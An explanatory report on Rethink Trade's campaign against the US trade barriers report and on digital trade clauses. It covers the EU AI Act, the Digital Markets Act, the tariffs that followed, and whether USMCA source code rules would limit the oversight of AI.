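# Rethink Trade's campaign against treating foreign AI and technology laws as trade barriers

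## Rethink Trade, the US trade barriers report and the dispute over technology laws

Rethink Trade is a US advocacy program that campaigns against the use of American trade policy to weaken other countries' technology laws. It is part of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group launched in February 2020. Much of the campaign concerns the National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers (the NTE report), which lists, by country, foreign laws and practices that hold back American business. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates US trade agreements, publishes the report each spring. In some years it has included the European Union's laws on artificial intelligence and on large online platforms. Rethink Trade argues that such laws do not belong in the report. The technology industry's trade associations reply that an act of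 Congress requires USTR to list them.

The program started in January 2022 under Lori Wallach, who had directed Global Trade Watch, the trade division of the consumer group Public Citizen, for 26 years, according to the Women's Media Center's *Lori Wallach*. Wallach fought the North American Free Trade Agreement and the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the 1990s and later became a leading figure in the debate over the Trans-Pacific Partnership, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Lori Wallach Bio* (2022). Daniel Rangel, the director of research and international advocacy, also came from Global Trade Watch. Rangel had earlier practised trade and competition law in Colombia and has written reports on digital trade and WTO law, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Daniel Rangel*.

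The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, explained why it wanted a trade program in *Lori Wallach Joins Economic Liberties as Director of ReThink Trade Program* (2021). It argued that modern trade agreements help a few global companies dominate each sector by obliging governments to guarantee those companies protections and privileges, often at the expense of workers and smaller, mainly domestic businesses. The group was already criticizing "digital trade" agreements, which it described as an attempt by Big Tech, its name for companies such as Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, to limit what regulators can do.

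### How USTR compiles the report

Congress created the report in 1984 by adding Section 181 to the Trade Act of 1974. The section, now 19 U.S.C. 2241 (*Estimates of barriers to market access*), requires USTR to identify and analyse foreign "acts, policies, or practices" that constitute "significant barriers to, or distortions of" US exports of goods and services, US direct investment abroad, or US electronic commerce. Congress added electronic commerce to the list in 1998. USTR must also estimate how much each practice distorts trade and, where feasible, how much more American firms would have sold or invested without it.

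The yearly cycle begins in September with a call for comments in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. For the 2026 edition, USTR's *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025) appeared on 15 September and gave companies, associations and members of the public until 30 October to file. It listed fourteen categories of barrier, and a technology law can fit several of them. Limits on cross-border data flows come under services, while a competition law can come under "anticompetitive practices" if the filer thinks a government is abusing it to inhibit trade. USTR asked filers to name the law, describe the problem and, if they could, estimate how much removing the law would increase exports, using one of four bands from under $25 million to over $500 million.

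The filings are public, except for confidential business information. USTR keeps complaints it leaves out of the report and may raise them in later talks with the country concerned.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology industry group, counted more than 300 enacted or pending measures in its comments for the 2024 report. Its comments for the 2027 report identify 778 barriers across 76 countries, according to *CCIA Submits List of Digital Trade Barriers for USTR’s Annual Report* (Jones, 2026). Part of that growth may come from three categories that CCIA added in 2026, one of which covers satellites and submarine cables.

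Over the winter, USTR staff combine the comments with material from US embassies, other agencies and the government's trade advisory committees. The report must reach the president, the Senate Finance Committee and the relevant House committees by 31 March. In the introduction to the 2025 edition, which FinTech BizNews' *Impact Of Foreign Barriers On U.S. Trade* (2025) reprints, USTR acknowledged that the methods behind some companies' estimates in the report are uncertain and declined to endorse them. It also warned readers not to add the estimates together.

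### What a listing does in law

A listing places duties on USTR but not on the foreign government, and it imposes no tariff and opens no legal case. USTR must report what it has done about each barrier, or explain why it has done nothing. It must also consult the congressional committees about possible responses, including an investigation under Section 301 of the same act. Section 301 allows USTR to investigate a foreign practice and retaliate, for example with tariffs. In a neighbouring provision, Congress tells USTR to take account of the report when it names countries that protect intellectual property poorly.

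The campaign often calls the entries "illegal trade barriers", and the American Economic Liberties Project's *USTR’s 2024 Trade Barrier Report Makes U.S. Trade Policy More Consistent* (2024) defines the report as a list of what the US government considers illegal. This misdescribes the statute, which covers any significant barrier, whether or not it breaks a trade agreement. The existence of a relevant agreement is only one of five factors that USTR must weigh. USTR has followed this reading in practice. The Hinrich Foundation's *USTR 2018 national trade estimate report on foreign trade barriers* (2018) notes that the 2018 edition covered barriers both consistent and inconsistent with international trading rules, and in its 2025 call for comments USTR asked only for "particular emphasis" on possible violations. CCIA itself accepts that many listed measures may fall outside trade rules.

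A law can appear in the report without breaking a trade agreement or discriminating against foreign firms, because Congress made neither a condition for listing. Rethink Trade therefore settles little by showing that a privacy or AI law breaks no agreement, or that it treats foreign and domestic firms alike. Mistaking the report for a list of violations hides what the dispute is about, because it implies that Rethink Trade could win by showing that a law breaks no agreement.

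Whether a law's purpose should count is a harder question. USTR tried to take purpose into account in 2024, when Katherine Tai, who then headed the agency, wanted to stop listing measures "without regard to whether they may be valid exercises of sovereign policy authority". William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes that statement in CSIS's *Moving from Missed Opportunities to Actual Harm* and rejects it. He argues that the only issue is whether a measure hurts Americans. The United States may decide to leave a barrier alone because it serves a good purpose, but in his view it is still a barrier. Reinsch relies partly on his experience working in Congress in 1974, which is weak support because Congress wrote Section 181 a decade later. The statute's text supports him better, since none of the five factors concerns a law's purpose. Still,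 the word "significant" gives USTR considerable discretion, and the statute does not require it to list every complaint.

Apart from any legal effect, a listing serves as a warning. In the National Foreign Trade Council's *Joint Association Memo on 2024 NTE Digital Trade Barrier Report* (2024), fifteen business associations told Congress that inclusion does not necessarily mean enforcement is coming but "puts that country on notice". USTR went further in its 2025 introduction, saying the report's purpose was to identify barriers "the U.S. Government seeks to remove". That stated purpose makes it hard to treat the report as a neutral inventory.

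For years, being listed in the US trade barriers report seemed to have few consequences. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg observed in *USTR Enumerates Foreign Trade Barriers Ahead of Tariff Announcement* (2025) that the report's contents changed little from one edition to the next and that USTR typically gave no indication of its next steps. Then the second Trump administration began to use foreign barriers as grounds for tariffs. By September 2025 another law firm, Cassidy Levy Kent, was advising clients in *Next Foreign Trade Barrier Report May Inform US Trade Negotiations* (2025) that the administration had relied on the report extensively in shaping tariff policy. The legal effect of a listing had not changed, but governments whose laws were listed now had more reason to worry.

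### Pressure and binding rules

Listing is one of two routes the campaign objects to. It works by putting pressure on the foreign government, which may amend its law, bargain over it or ignore the complaint. USTR can drop the entry the following year.

The other route is to write digital trade rules into agreements, as binding clauses that limit how governments may regulate data, software and online services. Two common types, both with exceptions, bar governments from restricting data transfers across borders and from demanding access to software source code. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, contains the broadest set that the United States has accepted. The campaign's word "illegal" can be accurate for a law that breaks such a rule, and the country responsible can face a formal dispute and, if it loses, trade retaliation.

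Binding rules also apply to the country that asked for them, whereas listing a European law in the NTE report places no obligation on American states. Wallach stressed the effect on American law in a March 2025 article for Compact magazine, warning that rules aimed at foreign governments would "boomerang." Rethink Trade's staff had found enacted or pending laws in 42 states that they thought the industry's preferred rules would undermine. Wallach's examples included a Montana law that restricts where companies may store genetic data and a Texas law that requires some online services to disclose information about their algorithms.

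USTR uses the report to prepare negotiations, and a complaint listed there can become a commitment in a trade agreement. But the presence of foreign AI laws in the report does not prove that any treaty forbids them, and a treaty clause can restrict a law that USTR has never listed.

### The two European laws

Two EU laws come up more than most in this dispute. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), from 2022, is a competition law for "gatekeepers", its term for the largest online platforms. A company generally becomes a gatekeeper by passing thresholds for size and number of users. It must then follow fixed rules, even if no regulator has proved that it harmed competition. For example, it may not rank its own products above rivals' on its platform, and it must let users install apps from outside its app store. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

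Companies object to the cost and to the choice of targets. CCIA complains in *2025 Digital Trade Barriers in the EU* (2025) that the duties overwhelmingly fall on US firms. When the European Commission named the first six gatekeepers in September 2023, five were American and the sixth was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Wallach answers that the law covers companies because of their size, not their nationality. The list is consistent with both claims, so the disagreement is over whether a neutral threshold that catches mostly American companies amounts to discrimination.

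The EU's 2024 AI Act sets duties according to the risk a system poses. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Systems in sensitive areas such as hiring or credit count as high-risk, and their makers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. In limited circumstances regulators can demand the source code of a high-risk system, which is one reason source code clauses matter to the campaign. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document their models and publish a summary of the training data.

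Both laws apply to American companies that serve the European market. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told USTR that each law costs, or is likely to cost, major US technology firms more than $100 million a year in direct compliance expenses. That is a large sum if correct, but Congress asked USTR to estimate lost exports, which are different from compliance costs.

The DMA also shows how a complaint in the report might lead to further action. Jamieson Greer, who now heads USTR, confirmed in April 2026 that the US government was discussing the law with the European Commission. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues for a Section 301 investigation if those talks fail. USTR would not need to show that the EU had broken a trade agreement either, because Section 301 also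 covers foreign practices that USTR finds "unreasonable" or discriminatory.

### The two positions

In Rethink Trade's account, the report has for years turned corporate lobbyists' "peeves" about other countries' laws into official US policy. It argues that Big Tech lost debates over privacy, competition and AI oversight in foreign parliaments and now fears losing them in Congress and the states, so it has turned to trade policy, where it can present rules that have little to do with trade as a defence of American business. Many of the targeted foreign laws resemble bills with support from both US parties. The campaign points out that the DMA shares many elements with the proposed American Innovation and Choice Online Act, and South Korea's app store law with the Open App Markets Act. In its view, the US government undercuts its own legislators when it calls such foreign laws trade barriers.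 The campaign also doubts that the exceptions in digital trade rules will protect public-interest laws, because Wallach reads decades of trade rulings on other subjects as showing that such exceptions seldom do.

The industry and the US Chamber of Commerce base their case first on the statute. In a memorandum, the National Foreign Trade Council and fourteen co-signatories argue that Congress told USTR to list significant barriers and did not authorise it to leave out those with a worthy purpose. They treat what to do about each barrier as a separate decision. The industry and the Chamber also say that foreign governments are using regulation to discriminate against American firms, and will do so more if Washington stays silent. In their view, digital trade rules leave room for legitimate laws, since the USMCA has exceptions for public policy and no trade agreement had stopped seventeen states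 from passing privacy laws by April 2024. The associations also reject the idea that only a few giant companies benefit from these rules. They argue that carmakers, drug companies and small exporters all move data across borders, and that the United States ran a $256 billion trade surplus in digitally enabled services in 2022.

### Timeline

- July 2023: Rethink Trade publishes *Undermining AI Regulation in the U.S. and Abroad*, which the Office of Rep. Schakowsky later cites in a letter to USTR about source code secrecy.
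- October 2023: USTR withdraws its support for several digital trade proposals at the WTO.
- 29 March 2024: USTR publishes a shorter report that leaves out the DMA but still criticises parts of the AI Act, as the software association SIIA (2024) notes. Rethink Trade praises the change and business groups condemn it.
- 31 March 2025: USTR issues a new edition that names both EU laws, to the approval of the industry group NetChoice (2025). At the launch of the "reciprocal" tariffs two days later, President Trump holds up the report and calls it a "special book", as St. Louis (2026) of Public Citizen recalls.
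- 31 March 2026: USTR releases the 2026 edition. In its announcement, USTR (2026) credits the trade deals that followed the tariffs with removing long-standing barriers.
- 28 October 2026: CCIA submits its 778 barriers for the 2027 report.

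## What the reports listed and what the US then asked for in tariff talks

The 2024 NTE report differs from the other editions of 2023 to 2026 because USTR cut most of its usual criticism of the DMA and of foreign laws that make companies store data locally. It brought much of this material back in 2025. The trade newsletter Inside U.S. Trade found a separate heading on data localization in 17 country chapters of the 2023 edition and in only three of the 2024 edition. The 2024 report also covered 59 markets, down from 64, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Barrier Report Shrinks as Businesses Fret* (2024).

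### What USTR cut and restored

The section on digital trade with the EU in USTR's *2024 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers* covers only taxes on digital services and "network usage fees", which would make large online services pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic. USTR left out the DMA. It mentioned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, only in passing, while discussing another proposal that might conflict with it.

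The AI Act stayed in the report, under intellectual property. USTR wrote that drafts of the law lacked "strong, consistent, and transparent" protection for proprietary information in source code that companies must disclose to the authorities. This complaint was narrower than calling the whole Act a barrier, because USTR did not argue that regulators should never see the code.

In 2025 the industry group NetChoice welcomed a "starkly different approach" in that year's report, which again listed both the DMA and the AI Act as barriers. *Statement on National Trade Estimates Report and Coercive Tariffs* (2025), a critique by the Digital Trade Alliance, a network of civil society and consumer groups, catalogues the report's digital entries. St. Louis's critique, *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (2026), does the same for the next edition. Both often name the country but not the law, so they do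 not show whether Korea's app store law was listed again.

| Law | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Criticised over source code | Listed | Listed |
| DMA | Absent | Listed | Listed |
| EU privacy law | GDPR mentioned in passing | EU listed for data transfer rules | EU listed for data protection law |
| Australian and Canadian news payment laws | Absent | Both countries listed for competition or revenue-sharing rules | Both countries listed for revenue-sharing rules |
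| Korea's app store law | Absent | Korea listed for competition or revenue-sharing rules | Korea listed for proposed competition rules and for revenue sharing |

In the 2026 edition, St. Louis found complaints about AI policies in five jurisdictions outside the EU, where the Digital Trade Alliance had found none a year earlier. The three that St. Louis describes concern industrial policy and who gets to sell AI equipment and services: Japan's subsidies for domestic AI capacity, and government purchasing rules in Korea and Ecuador. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026), USTR objected that Korea's science ministry had limited the bidding for advanced AI chips in May 2025. The EU AI Act remains the only law on AI's risks that either St. Louis or the Digital Trade Alliance names.

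### What the counts measure

The Digital Trade Alliance counted the jurisdictions in the 2025 report by type of rule, treating the EU as one jurisdiction. It found 27 with rules on cross-border data transfers, eight with digital taxes, six with competition or revenue-sharing rules, six with rules on removing online content and one, the EU, with AI regulation. A jurisdiction can appear under more than one heading, and AI regulation accounts for one of the 48 entries.

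That figure does not weight the AI Act for its size or influence. It also reflects how few governments had a general AI law by early 2025. South Korea had passed one the previous December, but the alliance recorded no complaint about it. Still, AI regulation was a small part of what USTR listed, and rules on moving data were the largest part. Someone who learned of the dispute from Rethink Trade's AI publications could easily expect the reverse.

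For 2026, St. Louis counted 34 jurisdictions with data transfer rules, nine with digital competition rules and six with revenue-sharing rules, and compared the last two figures with a combined six in 2025. Four jurisdictions appear in both of those groups, so the comparable total for 2026 is 11 rather than 15. Several of the 11 had only proposed a law.

Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* counts 22 jurisdictions with a section on digital barriers in the 2024 report, down from 28 in 2020. The consumer group offered this as proof that USTR had not abandoned the technology industry, as lobbyists claimed it had. The count does show that many digital complaints remained, but it does not capture what USTR removed within sections. The EU counts as one jurisdiction whether or not its section lists the DMA. The fall in data localization headings from 17 to three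 is better evidence of how much changed.

### Rethink Trade's statement of March 2024

Rethink Trade responded on the day the shorter report appeared, 29 March 2024. The American Economic Liberties Project's *USTR’s 2024 Trade Barrier Report Makes U.S. Trade Policy More Consistent* (2024) welcomed the removal of five foreign laws and matched them to four bills in Congress:

- Australia's News Media Bargaining Code and Canada's Online News Act, under which platforms pay for news, with the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act.
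- The DMA with the American Innovation and Choice Online Act.
- The GDPR with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act.
- South Korea's app store law, which requires stores to accept other payment systems, with the Open App Markets Act.

Wallach said that "Big Tech lobbyists are mad" because USTR no longer listed policies that Congress or the Biden administration was trying to enact at home.

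Rethink Trade's statement also acknowledged that USTR still treated aspects of the AI Act as trade barriers, along with parts of the EU's Data Act and its Digital Services Act, which governs online content. It noted that USTR had kept its complaints about digital services taxes, Korea's encryption policies and Kenya's data protection law. It said that USTR "rightly targets" Chinese and Russian data policies that serve state intrusion. Rethink Trade therefore accepts that some data laws belong in the report, but it wants USTR to consider why a government passed them.

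The DMA, which became the most contested of the five laws, shares several provisions with the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, with which it is paired. Both target very large platforms. They bar a platform from favouring its own products over those of businesses that depend on it, and from using those businesses' private data to compete with them. Both also protect users' ability to uninstall preloaded apps.

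The American bill and the DMA differ most in what an enforcer has to prove. The bill's central bans, including the one on self-preferencing, require proof that the conduct would materially harm competition. Companies could also defend conduct that they needed for privacy or security. The DMA requires no such proof and allows far fewer defenses. It also goes further, for example by making large messaging services work with smaller ones, so a company could comply with the American bill and still break the DMA.

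Rethink Trade is fair to say that the DMA "shares many elements" with the bill. The comparison also helps answer the charge that the DMA discriminates against American companies. The bill's main size test was a market value or annual US sales above $550 billion, while the DMA's market value threshold is €75 billion. American senators thus drafted a law that would fall even more heavily on a few American companies, and nobody supposes they did so to favour foreign rivals. It is therefore at least plausible that the EU had a neutral motive for the DMA.

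The pairings are weaker evidence that USTR was contradicting American policy, because none of the four bills had become law when the statement appeared. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 16 to 6 in 2022 but never reached a full Senate vote. USTR has no duty to treat a bill as national policy, even one with support in both parties.

### The dispute over the statute

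The industry based its reply on the text of Section 181. SIIA (2024) compared the new report with the section's wording and concluded that the report "does not live up to that standard". Nasr (2024), in *Why a USTR Report Represents Another Step Back for Digital Trade*, objected that USTR had dropped "many significant measures harming operations of U.S. digital exporters". Reinsch's argument, that a law's purpose matters only when the government decides how to respond, depends on the same reading.

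Tai also claimed to be following the statute. In the press release for the 2024 edition, USTR (2024) said it was returning the report to its "stated statutory purpose" and that every government has a "sovereign right to govern in the public interest". As examples of entries that had gone too far, Tai cited South African measures to make the economy fairer after apartheid, import licences for narcotics and explosives, and limits on trade in endangered species, but no technology laws.

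A few weeks later Tai gave senators a fuller argument, which Public Citizen quotes. She said the legislative history shows that Congress wanted USTR to use its powers to "deal with the identified barriers". On that reading, the report should list only barriers that the United States means to remove. It should leave out measures that protect the public, even those that affect trade, because the United States does not mean to remove them.

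The inference from Congress's hopes to a rule of exclusion is weak. Section 181 allows USTR to explain why it has not acted against a barrier, so Congress evidently expected some barriers to stay on the list without action. This supports the position of Reinsch and the associations.

USTR's definition also supported Tai's position. The 2024 report described trade barriers as measures that "unduly impede" international exchange, and it is hard to judge whether an obstacle is undue without considering its purpose. USTR could still reject false justifications, since it said that a government might claim a public purpose "pretextually". The statute did not change between 2024 and 2026, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* records that by 2026 the definition had changed to practices that "distort or undermine fair competition".

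Tai's USTR also applied the purpose test unevenly. The 2024 edition still listed the EU's chemical safety rules and several countries' halal certification requirements, which the American Economic Liberties Project called legitimate policies. The industry has the better reading of what the law requires USTR to identify. But each administration has used the discretion allowed by the word "significant" to suit its own trade policy.

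### From the list to the tariffs

The second Trump administration linked foreign technology rules to tariffs before it published its first NTE report. On 21 February 2025 the president signed a memorandum whose title referred to "overseas extortion" of American companies. In it, he threatened tariffs where a foreign government imposed a discriminatory or disproportionate tax, fine or other burden on these companies, and told USTR to consider reviving investigations of digital services taxes in six countries. A White House fact sheet added that the DMA and the Digital Services Act would face scrutiny.

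Business groups wanted the NTE report to guide the wider tariff review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on Foreign Trade Barriers* called the report the "obvious starting point" but objected to the 2024 deletions. On 2 April Trump held up the new edition while announcing the "reciprocal" tariffs. The Digital Trade Alliance concluded that the president had in essence declared a trade war on countries that dared to regulate Big Tech.

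The listed laws gave the administration a justification for tariffs and a set of demands for the talks that followed, but they did not determine each country's tariff rate. USTR calculated the rates from each country's goods trade surplus with the United States, which it treated as a stand-in for all barriers combined. Cambodia, which does not appear in the alliance's table of digital regulation, faced a 49% tariff. Australia, whose news payment law was back in the report, got the minimum of 10%.

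### What the deals asked for

The EU made few digital promises. In a joint statement of 21 August 2025, the EU and the US agreed to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, and both sides ruled out customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement did not name the DMA or the AI Act. The EU gave up little with its promise on network fees, since the European Commission had decided against such a plan in October 2023, according to the 2024 NTE report.

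Malaysia and Cambodia accepted broader terms in agreements signed on 26 October 2025. Both agreed not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against US companies "in law or in fact". The words "in fact" could cover a tax that is neutral on paper but falls mainly on American firms, and the industry says the DMA affects them in the same way. Malaysia also agreed to refrain from "measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services or products", to allow data transfers across "trusted borders", and not to require access to source code as a condition of doing business there.

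Neither Malaysia nor Cambodia appears in the Digital Trade Alliance's table for 2025. Washington seems more likely to have sought a standard set of terms and obtained them where it had the most leverage. If it had simply taken its demands from the NTE report, the countries with the most digital entries should have received the strictest digital clauses.

Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, found a similar emphasis across the early tariff deals. The US government's main digital concerns were taxes, data flows and customs duties on electronic transmissions. Newer commitments included non-discrimination and cybersecurity. Global Trade Alert expected later negotiations to include rules on AI and competition.

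### Which laws changed

The most visible changes were to digital taxes. India abolished its levy on online advertising from April 2025. Canada announced in June 2025 that it would rescind its digital services tax, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In Canada's case, the link to American pressure is hard to dispute. St. Louis still found the Canadian tax in the 2026 report, along with Canada's news payment law.

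The Commission has continued to enforce the DMA. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for preventing developers from steering users to cheaper offers (Digital Watch, *European Union reviews platform power in third annual Digital Markets Act report*). It also fined Meta (European Commission, *Commission publishes 2025 report on the Digital Markets Act implementation*, 2026). Three months after the joint statement, CCIA complained in *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers* (2025) that the Commission was still opening DMA investigations "solely against U.S. companies", including a new one into Google's treatment of news publishers in search results.

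In November 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. According to ITIF, Greer said that the DMA talks of April 2026 were taking place "really for the first time ever". If so, the US had listed the law in some years' NTE reports and omitted it from others without holding serious talks about it.

The EU did postpone part of the AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems remain law, but they were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and *Europe's regulatory double bind* (Perugini, 2026) reports that an amending law approved by the European Parliament in June pushed them back. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, during the dispute with Washington. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) attributes the proposal to worries among companies and policymakers about implementation and European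 competitiveness. Those worries were older than the tariffs, since Mario Draghi's report on the EU economy had criticised the burden of the EU's technology rules in September 2024. American pressure may have strengthened the case for delay, but the evidence for a domestic cause is more direct.

### After the Supreme Court ruling

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (cited in JETRO 2026) that the emergency powers law the president had used to impose the "reciprocal" tariffs did not authorise tariffs. The administration immediately replaced them with a 10% global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act, according to BDO's *Trade policy report Q1 2026* (2026). Section 122 tariffs expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

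The ruling did not cancel the trade deals. St. Louis argued that countries should not feel bound by promises they had made under an illegal threat, but USTR still counted those promises as gains when it announced the 2026 report a few weeks after the ruling.

The decision also left Section 301 untouched, and the administration turned to it. BDO describes new investigations into excess industrial capacity in dozens of economies, including the EU. By September 2026 USTR had scheduled a hearing in another Section 301 case, on German drug prices, so it was willing to use Section 301 against an EU country's domestic policy. The case that ITIF wants against the DMA was still only a proposal in June.

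The NTE report may become more useful to USTR now that the emergency tariffs are gone. A Section 301 case requires an identified foreign practice and a formal investigation, and the April 2025 tariffs required neither. USTR opened the comment period for the report's 2027 edition on 14 September 2026.

The European Parliament insisted that the EU be able to suspend its trade deal with the United States if US tariffs on products made from European steel and aluminium are still above 15% after 31 December 2026, according to the Consumer Choice Center's *US-EU Trade Deal*.

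## Legal analysis: would trade rules limit the oversight of AI?

Digital trade rules are binding, unlike entries in the NTE report. Rethink Trade bases its legal case mainly on three clauses of the USMCA, which it regards as the model the industry wants other agreements to follow.

### What the clauses forbid

The source code clause, Article 19.16, matters most for AI. As set out in the International Trade Administration's *Chapter 19 Digital Trade* (2023), it stops a government from demanding the source code of software owned by a person from another member country "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of that software". The ban also covers any algorithm expressed in the code, and the chapter defines an algorithm loosely, as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or getting a result.

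Regulators and courts can still order a company to hand over code or an algorithm "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

Under the data flow clause, Article 19.11, governments may not "prohibit or restrict" cross-border transfers of information, including personal information, that a covered company makes in the course of business. They may make an exception if it is necessary for a "legitimate public policy objective", provided the measure does not discriminate arbitrarily, disguise a trade restriction, or limit transfers more than necessary.

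The data location clause, Article 19.12, bars governments from requiring companies to "use or locate computing facilities" in a country as a condition of doing business there. The clause has no exception of its own, but a general exception in Article 32.1, which borrows from WTO law, applies to the whole chapter. That exception covers measures necessary to protect public morals, life or health, or to enforce certain other laws, such as those on privacy and safety.

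The chapter does not apply to government procurement, so a state can demand the source code of software it buys. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) counts this exemption among the chapter's flaws. It defends the source code clause as protecting intellectual property from forced disclosure.

### The 2023 report on AI

Rethink Trade published *Undermining AI Regulation in the U.S. and Abroad* in July 2023, while the Biden administration was negotiating the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework with Asian and Pacific countries. The American Economic Liberties Project's press release, *Tech Firms Seek to Hijack Biden's Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) Negotiations* (2023), says the industry wanted rules that would deny governments source code "or even detailed descriptions of algorithms". The group argued that agencies need this material to screen the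 automated systems that employers, lenders and police forces use, and to review generative AI. It said the rules would thwart four safeguards from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights: testing before deployment, independent evaluation, algorithmic impact assessments and ongoing monitoring.

The wording of Article 19.16 supports part of this argument. A law requiring every developer to submit its code before release would make disclosure a condition of sale, and a routine check of every product is hard to describe as a "specific" investigation. The exception does not obviously cover independent auditors, since they are not regulatory bodies, or a law that made companies publish how their algorithms work step by step.

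But much AI oversight does not require source code. Testers can give a system inputs and study its outputs, and an impact assessment can report a system's purpose and error rates without revealing the steps of its algorithm. The report also warned, in a passage that the Office of Rep. Schakowsky quotes, that secrecy rules would leave governments unable to "proactively monitor, investigate, review, or screen" AI. This overstates the effect on investigations, because the exception expressly allows them.

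The clause also doesn't fit today's AI models well. A chatbot's behaviour depends largely on its weights, the numbers produced by training, which are not source code in the ordinary sense. According to the same letter, technology lobbyists want to stop governments from requesting information about how weights operate. They would have little reason to ask for this if the existing clause clearly covered weights.

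### If the EU had accepted the clause

Suppose the EU had agreed to Article 19.16 in a treaty with the United States, and an American company wanted to sell hiring software in Europe. The AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk, so before putting it on sale the company would have to write technical documentation explaining the main design choices and the general logic of the system and its algorithms.

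This duty is a condition of sale, but it probably does not breach the clause. The company writes the file and, for hiring software, checks its own compliance, and authorities see the file if they ask for it. A general description of a system's logic also does not seem to count as access to an "algorithm expressed in" source code. Rethink Trade reads that phrase more broadly, but even on its reading, the exception should protect an authority that requests the file while examining a particular product.

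National regulators can demand source code only if they give reasons, need the code to judge whether the system complies, and have found that testing and documents are not enough. They must also keep the code confidential. A company that refuses could lose access to the market, so the demand may count as a condition of sale. But the exception closely fits such a demand, because the regulator is examining one system under a duty of secrecy.

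It is less clear how the trade rules apply to checks by outside assessors, which the Act requires before the release of some systems, including AI in many medical devices. These assessors, called notified bodies, are often private companies. They read the technical file and, as a last resort, can examine the trained model. The US could argue in a complaint that a private company is not a "regulatory body" and that a check required of every such product is not "specific". The EU could reply that the assessor performs a public function, that each check concerns one product, and that a trained model is not source code. The outcome is uncertain because the USMCA chapter does not define "regulatory body".

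Most of the AI Act would therefore comply with the USMCA clause. The clause would be a greater obstacle to a stricter law requiring companies to hand over their code before every release.

Trade commitments may already have discouraged the EU from writing a stricter law. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained internal European Commission documents through a freedom of information request. According to the news report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, they show that a digital trade agreement led the EU to restrict public authorities' and external auditors' access to source code in the draft AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had let notified bodies see source code, but the final law gives them access to trained models. This is the best evidence for Rethink Trade's concern, because the trade commitment narrowed the law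 without any dispute or ruling.

Irion's academic paper *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022) also supports the campaign's general concern. It argued that regulators and courts sometimes need source code, and that little was known about how much freedom the clauses leave them. *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), a policy brief from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, says that audits and legal compliance checks depend on access to source code. It criticizes both the clauses and their exceptions, and recommends removing the clauses or rewriting them to protect trade secrets while allowing for AI regulation.

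Irion co-wrote the Oxford brief, so the two works do not independently confirm each other. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CUSMA 2026 Reversing Big Tech's Power Grab* also warns that the clause "could impede" AI regulation, but it cites Rethink Trade's report.

### Texas and the other states

A Texas law, the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, conflicts with the clause more directly than the AI Act does. To protect children, it requires online services to make their algorithm code available to independent security researchers. The exception would not cover this requirement, because the researchers are not a regulatory body and need not be conducting an official investigation. Texas could still argue that the requirement is not a condition of selling or using the software.

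The conflict may be small in practice, because the Texas law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets. The US Constitution has also been a more immediate obstacle than trade law. In August 2024 a federal judge blocked the part of the law that contains the researcher requirement, on free speech grounds, after CCIA and NetChoice sued.

Rethink Trade included the SCOPE Act in a database of state policies that it released in September 2024. The American Economic Liberties Project's *100+ U.S. State Bills Jeopardized by Big Tech-Supported "Digital Trade" Scheme* (2024) gives these totals for 42 states and Washington, D.C.:

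| Subject | Bills and laws | Already law |
|---|---|---|
| Right to repair | 60 | 8 |
| AI | 39 | 6 |
| Children's online safety | 6 | 3 |
| Data privacy | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 20 |

Rethink Trade's staff selected policies considered since 2021 that they judged could conflict with rules in the USMCA or with similar rules proposed for other deals. Because they included only policies with a possible conflict, the total of 108 does not show what share of state technology laws is at risk. Of the 108 entries, 88 were not law.

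More than half the entries concern repair, where the legal argument is weakest. Repair laws make manufacturers share parts, manuals and diagnostic tools with owners and independent repair shops. Rethink Trade says the trade rules would block such requirements when the tools depend on algorithms. But a mechanic can run a diagnostic program without seeing its source code. A repair law would conflict with Article 19.16 only if it required manufacturers to disclose the code or the algorithm itself.

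*How Federal Trade Deals Threaten States' Crackdowns on Big Tech*, a Governing article by Rangel and Katie Hettinga of Rethink Trade, says the policies "could be affected". The press release goes further, saying that trade rules may "preempt" them, which suggests that a court would set the state law aside. But under 19 U.S.C. 4512, only the federal government, not a company, can ask a court to strike down a state law for breaching the USMCA.

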